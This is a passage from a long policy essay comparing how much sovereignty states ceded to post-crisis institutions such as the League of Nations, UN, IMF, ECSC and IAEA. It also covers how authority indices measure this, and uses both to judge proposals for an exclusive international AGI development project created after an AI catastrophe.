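# How much sovereignty states gave to international institutions founded after crises

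## The claim that a catastrophe would make states accept a single international AI project

After the First World War, the Depression of the 1930s, the Second World War and the first use of the atomic bomb, governments founded international institutions to keep such events from happening again. The League of Nations, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, the European Coal and Steel Community and the International Atomic Energy Agency all date from the four decades after 1918. Each received some authority that its members had previously kept for themselves, but the amount of sovereignty members gave up varied greatly. Sovereignty is a state's legal right to decide for itself within its territory, with no higher authority. A state can give up some of it by delegation, giving powers to a body that takes no instructions from governments, or by pooling, deciding jointly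 with other states under a rule that lets them outvote it.

Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence hope that an AI catastrophe, or a near miss, would lead states to accept a single international project with the exclusive legal right to develop AI above a set level of capability or computing power. The proposal for an exclusive project and the idea that a disaster would make it possible come mostly from different writers.

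### Two designs for an exclusive project

The usual starting point is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a short paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (October 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The proposed consortium would run a single, very secure facility, and nobody elsewhere could lawfully train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly, not just audits of finished models, because a system may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, and an audit afterwards would come too late.

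Member governments would enforce the limit by controlling computing hardware. They would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the limit, and would verify one another's compliance. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Computing power is practical to control because it is physical and easy to detect, and because few organisations had much of it in 2023. The paper quotes the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough for a leading model.

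Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the threshold would become less effective as algorithms improve, because a model of given ability would need less computing. They would therefore lower it over time. Each reduction would affect sovereignty by bringing more of the world's machines under the ban.

In return, members would get a share of the benefits, which would at first be scientific results from narrow systems, such as new medicines, and later the income from general systems if the consortium judged them safe. Any state could join the moratorium, but far fewer would take part in the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, also includes stopping other actors from developing advanced AI illegally among the consortium's tasks.

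Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether their proposal is politically feasible or what laws a ban would need. They do suggest that the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development could impose national moratoria and then build a treaty on them. They also cite three precedents, none of which gave an international body the sole right to do anything: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, the wartime secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and the trade agreement that let poorer countries obtain patented medicines.

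In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a far more specific design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He named it "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). MacAskill's design would give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the US government, in the hope that the US would then agree.

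Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join.

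States vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States holds 52%, and the other founders together hold 15%. Countries that obey the rules share 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale to states and companies, though companies get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These include what goals to train into a model, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

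Nothing can pass against American opposition, because everyone else together has only 48% of the vote, but the United States cannot pass a major decision without the support of five other founders. The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix is looser, requiring only two-thirds of the vote. Under that rule, the other founders' 15% would be just enough when added to the American 52%.

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and MacAskill worries that the US might let its partners help build AGI and then seize the data centres. He would therefore give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, he would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the model until two-thirds of the founders agreed. Members would also promise not to train any model above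 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the 2023 paper. Non-members that respected the limit would receive cheap access to some models, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that ignored it would lose all AI-related trade.

The US government would find even this much restraint hard to accept. MacAskill thinks that shared costs, foreign talent and secure chip supplies might persuade it, and that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or to supply China instead. He admits that many such threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks they would seem more likely to governments that believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first.

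### Where the catastrophe comes in

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and only tentatively believes that such a project is feasible and desirable. He is more confident that someone should work out the details now, "in case some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment". He treats such an event as a contingency, and his proposed route starts with advocacy inside the United States, followed by talks with a small group of democracies.

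Others give catastrophe a much larger role. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. Its examples of a crisis are financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, autonomous weapons that cross a red line and provoke a deadly response, and model failures that expose how little control people have. In such a crisis, the paper argues, resistance to change may collapse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, would make world leaders act. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell recounts that the head of one AI company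 expects the same and regards such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative is that governments never step in.

None of this is a prediction that states would create an exclusive project. Russell discusses government action in general. Under the preparations Chatham House recommends, governments could draft crisis measures in advance but put off the hard questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the measures come up for approval. Not all supporters of strong controls want to wait for a catastrophe. Miotti, who co-wrote the consortium paper three years earlier, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also seeks a ban.

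The full claim therefore combines one set of writers' proposal for an exclusive project with another set's idea that a catastrophe would create a political opening. It assumes that the opening would be large enough for states to accept the project.

### The six powers test

One way to judge how large the political opening would have to be is to identify the powers a project would need to be exclusive in practice as well as on paper. The two designs imply six such powers.

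1. The sole right to develop. Only the project may train AI above the threshold. Without this it is one more laboratory, and states have often shared laboratories without giving up their own research.

2. A ban binding on everyone else, including states that never joined. This is harder than it sounds, because a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that approve it by their own constitutional procedures. Both designs try to close the gap with trade pressure, the 2023 paper by withholding chips and MacAskill's by cutting off AI-related trade. Pressure of that sort may work, but a state that can bear the cost remains legally free to go ahead.

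3. Decisions that bind a dissenting great power. Somebody has to set the threshold, lower it as algorithms improve, and decide when a model is safe to use. If the United States or China may disregard any ruling it dislikes, the ban lasts as long as both happen to agree with it. MacAskill's voting rules supply part of this power: the other founders can stop the United States from deploying a model, but they can never oblige it to take a step that it votes against.

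4. Inspection without case-by-case consent. A government that can refuse each visit can hide a training run for as long as it likes. Hausenloy and colleagues leave verification to the member states and note that similar schemes may require physical access to data centres. They do not say what happens when a member shuts the door.

5. Means of enforcement. Finding a forbidden training run achieves little unless someone can stop it, whether by cutting off supplies, by shutting down the machines or, at the extreme, by force. MacAskill's kill switches are a real instrument of this kind, but they reach only the project's own data centres. A secret one elsewhere would have no such switch.

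6. No easy exit. Exit here means a member's legal or practical ability to leave or to stop obeying. A state that walks out with trained staff, chips and knowledge could restart the race just when the technology had become most valuable. MacAskill's draft treaty contains no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, silence on the point usually leaves members with no right to withdraw, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The practical side of exit is another matter, and the split weights are there to deal with it.

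Many useful institutions have only one or two of these powers, or weak versions of several. An exclusive project has less room for gaps, because a rival developer can exploit one missing power even if the project has the other five. The project must also be able to use its powers in practice, since governments may never let a body exercise an authority that its charter grants. The Baruch Plan, an American scheme of 1946 for international ownership of dangerous atomic activities, probably came closest to proposing all six powers for another technology, but states never adopted it.

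### The argument in four premises

With the six powers in hand, the claim becomes an argument that a reader can take apart:

1. A catastrophe makes the danger of advanced AI plain to the governments that matter.
2. States that see the danger give up authority to an international body.
3. The authority they give includes the powers that exclusivity needs.
4. They leave those powers in place when the fear fades.

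If all four premises hold, states create an exclusive project and it lasts. Each premise assumes the earlier ones, and any of them could fail. Governments might blame a disaster on one careless company and draw no lesson about AI itself. They might recognise the danger but respond with domestic laws, or with a faster programme of their own so as not to depend on anyone else's. They might found an international body but give it only a budget, a secretariat and the right to ask questions. Or they might give it all the powers it needs, then take them back five years later under a new government with other priorities. The last possibility matters a good deal because the monopoly would have to survive at least until somebody knew how to build AI safely. Even the interim arrangements in MacAskill's draft treaty could run until 2045.

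The claim requires all four premises to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). A defender of the claim can fairly answer that a terrible enough shock would strengthen all four premises together, so 80% is too low for the later ones. Whether shocks have that effect is partly a historical question. History helps most with the second, third and fourth premises, which concern what frightened governments handed over to international institutions, which powers that included, and how long they left those powers there.

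Most of the evidence comes from the founding of five international institutions. Each was founded after a shock, with a delay that ranged from almost nothing for the United Nations to twelve years for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Institution | Founded | Shock before it | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 1920 | First World War | Settle disputes between states and deter aggression |
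| United Nations | 1945 | Second World War | Maintain international peace and security |
| International Monetary Fund and World Bank (the Bretton Woods institutions, after the site of their founding conference) | 1944 conference; treaties in force 1945 | Depression and currency disorder of the 1930s; Second World War | Keep exchange rates orderly; lend for reconstruction and development |
| European Coal and Steel Community | 1951 treaty; in force 1952 | Second World War, the third war between France and Germany in 70 years | Run a common market in coal and steel, the materials of war, for six states |
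| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | Atomic bombings of 1945 and the arms race that followed | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that material does not go into weapons |

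## What it means to give up sovereignty, and how it is measured

In 1950 the House of Commons debated whether Britain should join the talks on a European Coal and Steel Community. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) records that Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, was asked whether he would give up any national sovereignty in any circumstances, and said yes. He said national sovereignty was "not inviolable" and that he would consider giving some of it up if "the conditions and the safeguards" satisfied him.

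People say a state is "giving up sovereignty" when it accepts a rule, agrees that other states can outvote it, hands a decision to a person or body that takes no orders from it, or joins an arrangement it cannot leave. A state can do one of these without doing the others.

### Obligation, pooling, delegation and exit

A state gives up the least sovereignty when it merely accepts an obligation. A government that signs a treaty to cut tariffs must cut them, but it agreed to the terms, and nobody can add to them later without its consent. Governments have signed such treaties for centuries. If each one counted as a surrender of sovereignty, the term would not distinguish joining the League of Nations from signing a fishing agreement.

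Pooling and delegation take more sovereignty from a state, because decisions can then go against its wishes. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, explain that states delegate authority *to* a body and pool it *in* one. An independent body with delegated authority may start to pursue its own aims, while a state that pools authority may be outvoted. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, quote the political scientist David Lake, who thinks that much of the concern about international organisations is really about pooling, and that popular debate often misses the distinction.

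A state can pool and delegate a great deal and still keep the right to leave. *International Authority* (2017), a chapter from the same research project, discusses the British debate about the European Union, in which opponents of membership complained that the EU undermined Parliament's authority and some defenders replied that Parliament's sovereignty remained intact. The chapter supports the opponents' view of the concept, though not their policy, because an organisation can have authority over a state that is free to leave it. Both sides were partly right, since EU law bound Britain while it was a member and Britain was able to leave in 2020.

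An international institution can make a government act against its will only if its decisions are binding and it can make them independently of its members. According to Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021) in *The International Authority Database*, decisions of NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, bind its members tightly, but every member must agree to them first, so any government can block a proposal. By their account, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has considerable freedom in what it recommends, but no state has to follow its recommendations.

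Other organisations combine a lot of pooling with hardly any delegation, or the reverse. In the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping safety, governments decide on regulations, conventions and the budget by simple majority, while a staff of about 300 provides mostly secretarial support. Since 1972 the IMO has also used a procedure that treats a member as having ratified a rule unless it objects in time.

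In every field except peacekeeping, the secretariat of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has the sole right to propose policy, but each member state can veto it. ECOWAS also has a court that hears cases from private individuals. Hooghe and colleagues place ECOWAS in the top tenth of their sample on delegation but the bottom third on pooling, while they place the IMO in the top tenth on pooling.

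### The Measure of International Authority

Those placings come from the Measure of International Authority (MIA), which scores 76 organisations for every year from 1950, or from their founding. The researchers read treaties, protocols and rules of procedure and answer a fixed set of questions about them. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016) lists 34 items, which produce 57 to 134 observations a year for each organisation, depending on how many bodies and lines of policy it has. The original data stop in 2010, but the current release continues to 2019. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) recommends this release over an earlier version that had a small coding error in some delegation scores.

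The questions cover six areas of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that break their financial obligations, and making policy. Each area gets one score for delegation and one for pooling, both between 0 and 1.

The delegation score starts with who sits on each body. A permanent secretariat scores 1 if it has at least one formal mark of independence, such as an oath or a rule against government interference. An executive board scores 0 if all its members take voting instructions from governments, 0.33 if at least half but not all do, and 1 if fewer than half do. An assembly's score ranges from 0 if governments choose all its members to 1 if voters elect at least half of them.

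Each area's score is the mean of three components. The first, agenda setting, is the average score of all the bodies that may put proposals forward. The second, the final decision, is the score of the most independent body involved. The third covers courts and arbitration, with seven questions such as whether states can opt out and whether rulings bind them. The organisation's score is the mean of the six area scores.

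Suppose an independent secretariat and a council of government delegates draft a budget together, governments alone adopt it, and no court exists. Agenda setting scores 0.5, the average of 1 for the secretariat and 0 for the council. The other two components score 0, so delegation over the budget averages 0.17. This score is low but not unusual, and about three-quarters of the budget scores in the data are at least as high.

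States rarely delegate final decisions. The average delegation score at that stage is 0.05, and the median is 0. Hooghe and colleagues find only two cases of a secretariat taking final decisions. The Commonwealth's secretariat has done so on financial compliance since 2004, and the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community decided the budget and some policy from 1952 to 1967.

The pooling score starts with the voting rule. It is 0 if states decide individually, 0.33 if they decide by unanimity, 0.66 if they decide by a supermajority such as two-thirds, and 1 if they decide by a simple majority. The researchers then multiply this score by two weights. The first is 1 if the decision is fully binding, 0.75 if it is conditionally binding, and 0.25 if it is non-binding. The second covers national ratification. It is 0.25 if every member must ratify the decision and 0.5 if the decision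 binds only the states that ratify it.

| Voting rule | Binding, no ratification | Binds only states that ratify | Binds once every state ratifies | Not binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Supermajority | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Simple majority | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A treaty that needs unanimity and then ratification by all scores 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.08. A majority vote on a recommendation scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and a binding decision by supermajority scores 0.66. When both weights apply, the researchers multiply them, so a conditionally binding decision that only ratifying states must obey keeps 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of its voting score. As with delegation, they combine agenda setting with the final decision and average over the six areas. If several bodies of governments share the final decision, they count the one with the strictest voting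 rule, because a state has its best chance of blocking a decision there.

Only two of the twelve entries in the table, the binding supermajority and the binding simple majority, describe a rule under which a state may have to obey a decision it rejected. In the other ten, a state can avoid being bound by voting no, declining to ratify, or ignoring the result. A majority decision that binds only willing states still scores 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a binding unanimous one, although neither can bind a state against its will. The scale's designers could reasonably reply that it measures movement away from states acting alone, and that even a unanimous council is a step in that direction. But in that case, a middling pooling score is weak evidence that states have accepted the risk of being bound by decisions they oppose.

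According to Hooghe and colleagues, the average level of pooling in final decisions is equivalent to that of an organisation that takes binding budget decisions by supermajority and all other decisions by consensus. In such an organisation, a member can be outvoted only on the budget.

Delegation and pooling are only weakly correlated. Across organisations in 2010 the correlation was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rises to 0.27 when all years from 1950 are included. Organisations therefore can't be placed on a single scale of strength where more delegation goes with more pooling. If a state is willing to set up an independent secretariat, we can't infer much about whether it would let other states outvote it.

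Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with many members tend to have more delegation and more pooling, while those covering a broader range of policies tend to have more delegation but less pooling. They explain the second pattern by arguing that a wide remit creates more work for an independent secretariat, but also more chances for a lost vote to embarrass a government at home. It is hard to know whether an AI project's remit would count as broad or narrow, because it would formally have one task, but that task would affect defence, employment and most of the economy.

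### Authority over members, or over the organisation itself

Five of the six areas in the MIA concern how an organisation manages its own affairs. The sixth, policy making, includes most of what worries people about giving up sovereignty, but it counts for only one-sixth of the score.

A hypothetical international AI authority shows the effect. It sets computing limits by simple majority, and these bind every member immediately. Its other decisions are also binding but require unanimity. Such an authority would be revolutionary, yet its pooling score would be only (1 + 5 × 0.33) / 6, or 0.44. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, has a median score above 0.60 because it has abolished the national veto in all six areas, although nobody thinks it has more power over states than the AI authority would.

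The International Atomic Energy Agency is also among the heavy poolers, for a similar reason. Two-thirds of its Board of Governors and General Conference can suspend a member, a rule that scores 0.66 on the voting scale, while the median organisation scores 0 on suspension. Suspension takes away a state's rights as a member but does not give inspectors access to its reactors. For that, the agency depends on agreements with the states it inspects. The suspension rule therefore helps to give the agency its high score but would do little to deter a government planning a secret weapons programme.

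The scores also depend on how the researchers constructed them. In their 2014 version, which covered 72 organisations, Hooghe and Marks found that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had the most pooling of all in 2010. In a comparison of only 33 organisations using the 2017 version, the Fund ranks 18th and the Bank 11th for the same year. NATO scored 0 on pooling in the earlier version, whereas the later scale gives 0.33 to any binding unanimous decision. The correlation between pooling and delegation was 0.02 in the earlier version and is 0.14 in the later one. It is weak in all versions, so that finding is more reliable than any organisation's exact rank.

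### The International Authority Database

Zürn and colleagues built their database partly to shift the focus away from internal governance. It covers 34 organisations between 1920 and 2013 and records what each may do to its members in seven functions: setting the agenda, making rules, monitoring compliance, interpreting the rules in disputes, enforcing them, producing knowledge, and evaluating the organisation's own work. They score autonomy and bindingness separately for each function.

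Autonomy depends on which body decides and by what vote. The body can be an assembly of all members, a governing council of some members, or an independent organ, and it can decide by unanimity, qualified majority or simple majority, which makes nine combinations. An assembly acting unanimously has the least autonomy, and an independent organ acting by simple majority has the most. The scale for bindingness depends on the function. For rules, it runs from advice to directly binding decisions. For monitoring, an organisation that may inspect on site ranks higher than one that only collects states' reports about themselves.

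After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, the researchers take the geometric mean, which is the square root of autonomy times bindingness:

authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)

An organisation with 0.5 for both autonomy and bindingness scores 0.5. One with 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for bindingness has the same ordinary average but scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A zero for either makes the score zero, so the IPCC's freedom to make recommendations adds nothing to its score if no government is bound by them. If more than one body performs a function, only the highest score counts. The organisation's total is the sum of its scores for the seven functions, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

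In 2010 the average total score was 0.27. The European Union scored 0.70, the United Nations 0.62 and the IMF 0.54. These three organisations, which have roots in the founding period after the Second World War, were among the four highest. The World Bank came just behind the IMF. Zürn and colleagues compare the 2010 rankings of 33 organisations that appear in both datasets.

| Organisation | International Authority Database | MIA, delegation | MIA, pooling |
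|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| United Nations | 2 | 19 | 7 |
| IMF | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| World Bank | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| UNESCO | 16 | 26 | 1 |
| NATO | 19 | 28 | 32 |
| Bank for International Settlements | 26 | 9 | 3 |

UNESCO drops from first place to the middle when organisations are ranked by what they can do to states. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, falls much further because it has no authority to make rules. The EU rises. It makes much of its law by majority vote, but its members keep their vetoes over new members and treaty change, which probably explains most of its low place on pooling. The UN also rises, because the MIA measures whether an organisation can punish members that fail to pay, whereas the newer database covers what happens when members break substantive rules, for which the Security Council can impose sanctions.

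The International Authority Database is the better guide to how much sovereignty states have given up, but its high scores also need careful interpretation. Much of the IMF's score comes from the conditions attached to its loans and the monitoring that goes with them. Those conditions mainly constrain governments that need to borrow.

The UN's score has a different weakness. The Security Council has fifteen members, but its Resolution 1540 obliged every UN member to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, without asking all of them for consent. For most of the world that is a real loss of control. The nine combinations do not include a veto held by five named states, however. They also treat a council that acts unanimously as a greater loss of sovereignty than an assembly that acts by simple majority, because most members have no seat on the council. The order should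 be reversed for great powers with permanent seats, which could block the council but might lose a vote in the assembly. These are the states that an exclusive AI project would have to bind.

NATO's ranking is also puzzling, because Zürn and colleagues write that it falls in the bottom quarter of their sample, but their comparison puts it 19th of 33. An organisation can score points for a secretariat that shapes the agenda even if its members keep full control of every important decision.

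The scores for separate functions are more informative than the totals. Averaged over all organisations and years, agenda setting scores 0.45, interpretation 0.37, rule making 0.32, enforcement 0.17 and monitoring 0.14. States let international bodies propose, draft and judge much more readily than they let them check or punish. The three security organisations in the sample also have less authority than those that manage coffee or fish stocks. Both patterns count against the idea of an exclusive project, which would need strong inspection and enforcement in a field that governments consider vital to their security. However, these are averages over ordinary times, and a defender of the catastrophe argument expects an exception.

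### Written rules and what states do

Both research groups code what treaties and rulebooks contain. *International Authority* compares this to studying the speed limit without studying how many people speed. This lets anyone check the coding against the text, but practice can differ greatly from the written rules.

The best-known example comes from the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, an informal understanding, let a government block a majority decision by declaring that a vital national interest was at stake. The written rules still provided for majority voting, so a score based on the text alone would have overstated how much sovereignty the members had given up.

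In 1982 Margaret Thatcher tried to use the understanding to block a deal on farm prices and so win a reduction in Britain's budget contribution. The other governments refused, arguing that the interest had to concern the proposal itself. The chapter concludes that an informal rule, unlike a written one, lasts only as long as the participants agree that it exists. The later record supports this. Between 10 and 20 per cent of EU legislation since the Single European Act of 1986 has passed against the formal opposition of a losing minority. Even so, a written power that governments have agreed not to use can remain in a treaty for many years, and neither measure would distinguish it from a power in use.

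Some of the powers that an exclusive AI project would need are missing from both indices. Neither has an item for a monopoly, where states lose the right to carry out an activity themselves. Both measure authority over members, so they cannot capture a ban on outsiders. Neither scores how hard it is for a state to leave. The MIA has an item on suspension, but it concerns an organisation that wants to remove a state. Zürn and colleagues also define authority as something that states recognise without coercion, which excludes the controls that victors place on a defeated enemy.

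The data cover some of the institutions founded after crises only partly or not at all. The Coal and Steel Community has no separate entry in the MIA and appears as the first years of the EU's series, alone until 1957 and together with the European Economic Community from 1958. The newer database does not include the IAEA. Hooghe and colleagues acknowledge that their theory rests on one historical case, the liberal order after the Second World War, in which the United States was dominant and no further world war occurred. Their figures begin in 1950, so they exclude the League of Nations, which dissolved in 1946.

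## The League of Nations: decisions that needed every member's consent

The League of Nations came into being on 10 January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice that ended the First World War. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, was the first part of the peace treaty with Germany. The League had 42 members when its Assembly first met that year and 58 at the end of 1935. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The great powers had permanent seats on the smaller Council, and other states took turns in the remaining seats. A Secretariat in Geneva served both bodies.

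### What members promised and who decided

Under Article 5, a decision of the Assembly or the Council needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. There were a few exceptions; for example, a majority could settle procedure, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. *Essential Facts about the League of Nations*, a handbook by the League's Secretariat, explains that a member that abstained counted as absent, so only a vote against could block a decision (League of Nations, 1936).

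In Article 10, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack. If an attack came, the Council would "advise upon the means by which this obligation shall be fulfilled", but members did not have to follow its advice.

Articles 12 and 15 dealt with disputes. Members promised to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and not to go to war until three months after the ruling or report. If the Council could not settle a dispute, it published a report with recommendations. The votes of the disputing states did not count towards unanimity. If all the other Council members agreed on the report, no member could go to war with a party that complied with it, but the parties did not have to accept its recommendations. If they disagreed, members were free to act as they thought right, and could lawfully go to war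 after the three months.

Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these promises automatically committed an act of war against all the others, which undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. This duty did not depend on a vote, but no League body had the authority to rule that a breach had occurred or to order a government to close its ports. The provision on armed force was weaker still. The Council had to recommend what troops, ships and aircraft each member should contribute, but according to the Secretariat's handbook, members had no legal obligation to send them. On the pooling scale that Hooghe and colleagues apply to later institutions, a non-binding decision by unanimity scores 0.08 out of 1.

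### The force that Britain and the United States refused

France wanted the League to have its own armed force. President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant, and 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, lists the French delegates as Léon Bourgeois and Ferdinand Larnaude, dean of the Paris law faculty. Bourgeois proposed an international force stationed in France, which he called the strategic centre of Europe, according to a Reuter report of February 1919, *Proposed International Force*. He argued that Britain and the United States could do without such a force because the Channel and the ocean protected them, but that France had only a land frontier. The French also asked for international checks on armaments and, as a lesser alternative to an army, a permanent staff to plan joint operations.

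Wilson replied that no nation would accept a unified command in peacetime. The Allies had accepted one in 1918, he said, only because the danger was immediate. He also thought that the American constitution ruled out foreign control of US forces, and that an international army would replace national militarism with international militarism. Robert Cecil, for Britain, also opposed the plan and warned the French that pressing too hard might leave them with no League and no American or British help.

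Wilson's point about immediate danger casts doubt on the idea that a catastrophe produces lasting authority. He made it three months after the armistice, when the memory of the war was still fresh, and he assumed that the willingness to share command had already gone.

The French obtained only a commission to advise the Council on military questions (Article 9) and a promise that members would exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments (Article 8). The Taranaki Daily News' *League of Nations* (1919) reported that in July 1919 the French foreign minister, Stephen Pichon, was still promising to press for Bourgeois's amendment. As a substitute, Britain and the United States signed treaties promising to defend France against an unprovoked German attack. The US Senate never approved the American treaty, and the British treaty lapsed because it depended on the American one.

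### The Senate and Article 10

The Covenant also needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In August 1919 Wilson told senators that Article 10 was "the very backbone of the whole covenant", although he described the obligation as moral, not legal. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, feared that it would commit American soldiers to defending other countries' borders. He proposed a reservation under which the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in each case. Wilson thought this would destroy the treaty and urged Democrats to vote against it. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with and without Lodge's reservations. In March 1920 a version with reservations received a majority, 49 votes to 35, but fell seven short of two-thirds.

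The United States would have had a permanent seat on the Council and could probably have blocked any advice under Article 10 that it disliked. Opponents of the article were therefore refusing an obligation that nobody could have enforced on the country. Party rivalry, Wilson's refusal to compromise and some senators' opposition to any League also helped keep the country out. But the March vote suggests that most senators would have joined a League that let Congress decide whether to defend another member.

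The United States remained cautious about the League. The US State Department's annotated *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* records that under the separate peace with Germany in 1921, no League action could bind the United States without its express consent. In 1935 the Senate voted 52 to 36 in favor of joining the international court associated with the League, but this again fell short of the required two-thirds.

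### The resolutions of 1921

The United States, the world's largest economy, was outside the League, so members that cut off trade with an aggressor risked losing the business to American firms, or clashing with the US Navy if they tried to stop American trade. In October 1921 the Assembly adopted amendments to Article 16 and nineteen resolutions to guide members until the amendments came into force. Too few members ratified the amendments, so this guidance was still in use in 1935, when New Zealand's Evening Post reprinted it in *Economic Sanctions*.

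The fourth resolution made it each member's duty to decide for itself whether a state had broken the Covenant. Under the same resolution, a member that neglected its duties under Article 16 would violate the treaty. A government that wanted to stay out could therefore do so without defying the Covenant, by concluding that no breach had occurred. Under other resolutions, the Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan, some states could delay, and pressure would increase by stages. Members would cut off a civilian population's food only if all other measures had clearly failed.

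The Secretariat believed that Article 16 had always left each state to identify the aggressor for itself. On that reading, the fourth resolution only spelled out what the Covenant already implied. The rules on timing made a bigger change, because they turned an immediate and total boycott into a gradual one.

Two years later, members tried to settle how far Article 10 obliged them to use force. A resolution before the Assembly would have let each government decide this for itself as well. Persia cast the only vote against it, which was enough to block it under the unanimity rule.

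### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. China first appealed under Article 11, which allowed the League to take any "wise and effectual" action to safeguard peace but did not exclude the votes of the parties to the dispute. In October the Council voted on a call for Japan to withdraw its troops by a fixed date. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Japan's vote alone defeated it. China then turned to Article 15, under which Japan's vote did not count. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that found against Japan, with Siam abstaining. Members agreed not to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, but they imposed no economic sanctions. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

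### Sanctions on Italy, 1935 and 1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member, on 3 October 1935. This was the only time members applied Article 16's economic sanctions, and they began quickly. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, reprints the minutes.

On 7 October the Council voted on its report under Article 15. Thirteen members and Ethiopia voted for it and Italy voted against. The president left out Italy's and Ethiopia's votes, as parties to the dispute, and declared the report unanimous. He then asked each member for its opinion of a second report, which found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and everyone except Italy agreed.

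Two days later the president of the Assembly told delegates that he needed "the assent of each Government individually" and would not propose a vote, but would treat silence as agreement. The Italian delegate, Pompeo Aloisi, objected and complained that the League had taken seventeen months over Manchuria but only one over Italy. Austria, Hungary and Albania declined to take part, citing their economic and political ties to Italy. The Assembly then recommended that members set up a committee to coordinate their measures, which drew up five proposals.

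| Proposal | Adopted in 1935 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| I | 11 October | No arms for Italy; an end to restrictions on arms for Ethiopia |
| II | 14 October | No loans, credit or new share capital for the Italian state, companies or individuals |
| III | 19 October | No imports from Italy, except gold and silver |
| IV | 19 October | No exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, tin and several other metals |
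| V | 19 October | Help for members that lost trade |

Each government had to put the proposals into effect under its own laws. Canada, for example, used its customs legislation and the act that had carried out the peace treaties. The trade bans started on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion. About fifty states took part, although the League could not order any of them to. States that refused faced little penalty. According to *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*, a news report from Geneva, Nicolae Titulescu of Romania wanted to penalise Austria and Hungary for refusing, but the committee only forbade them to profit from the sanctions.

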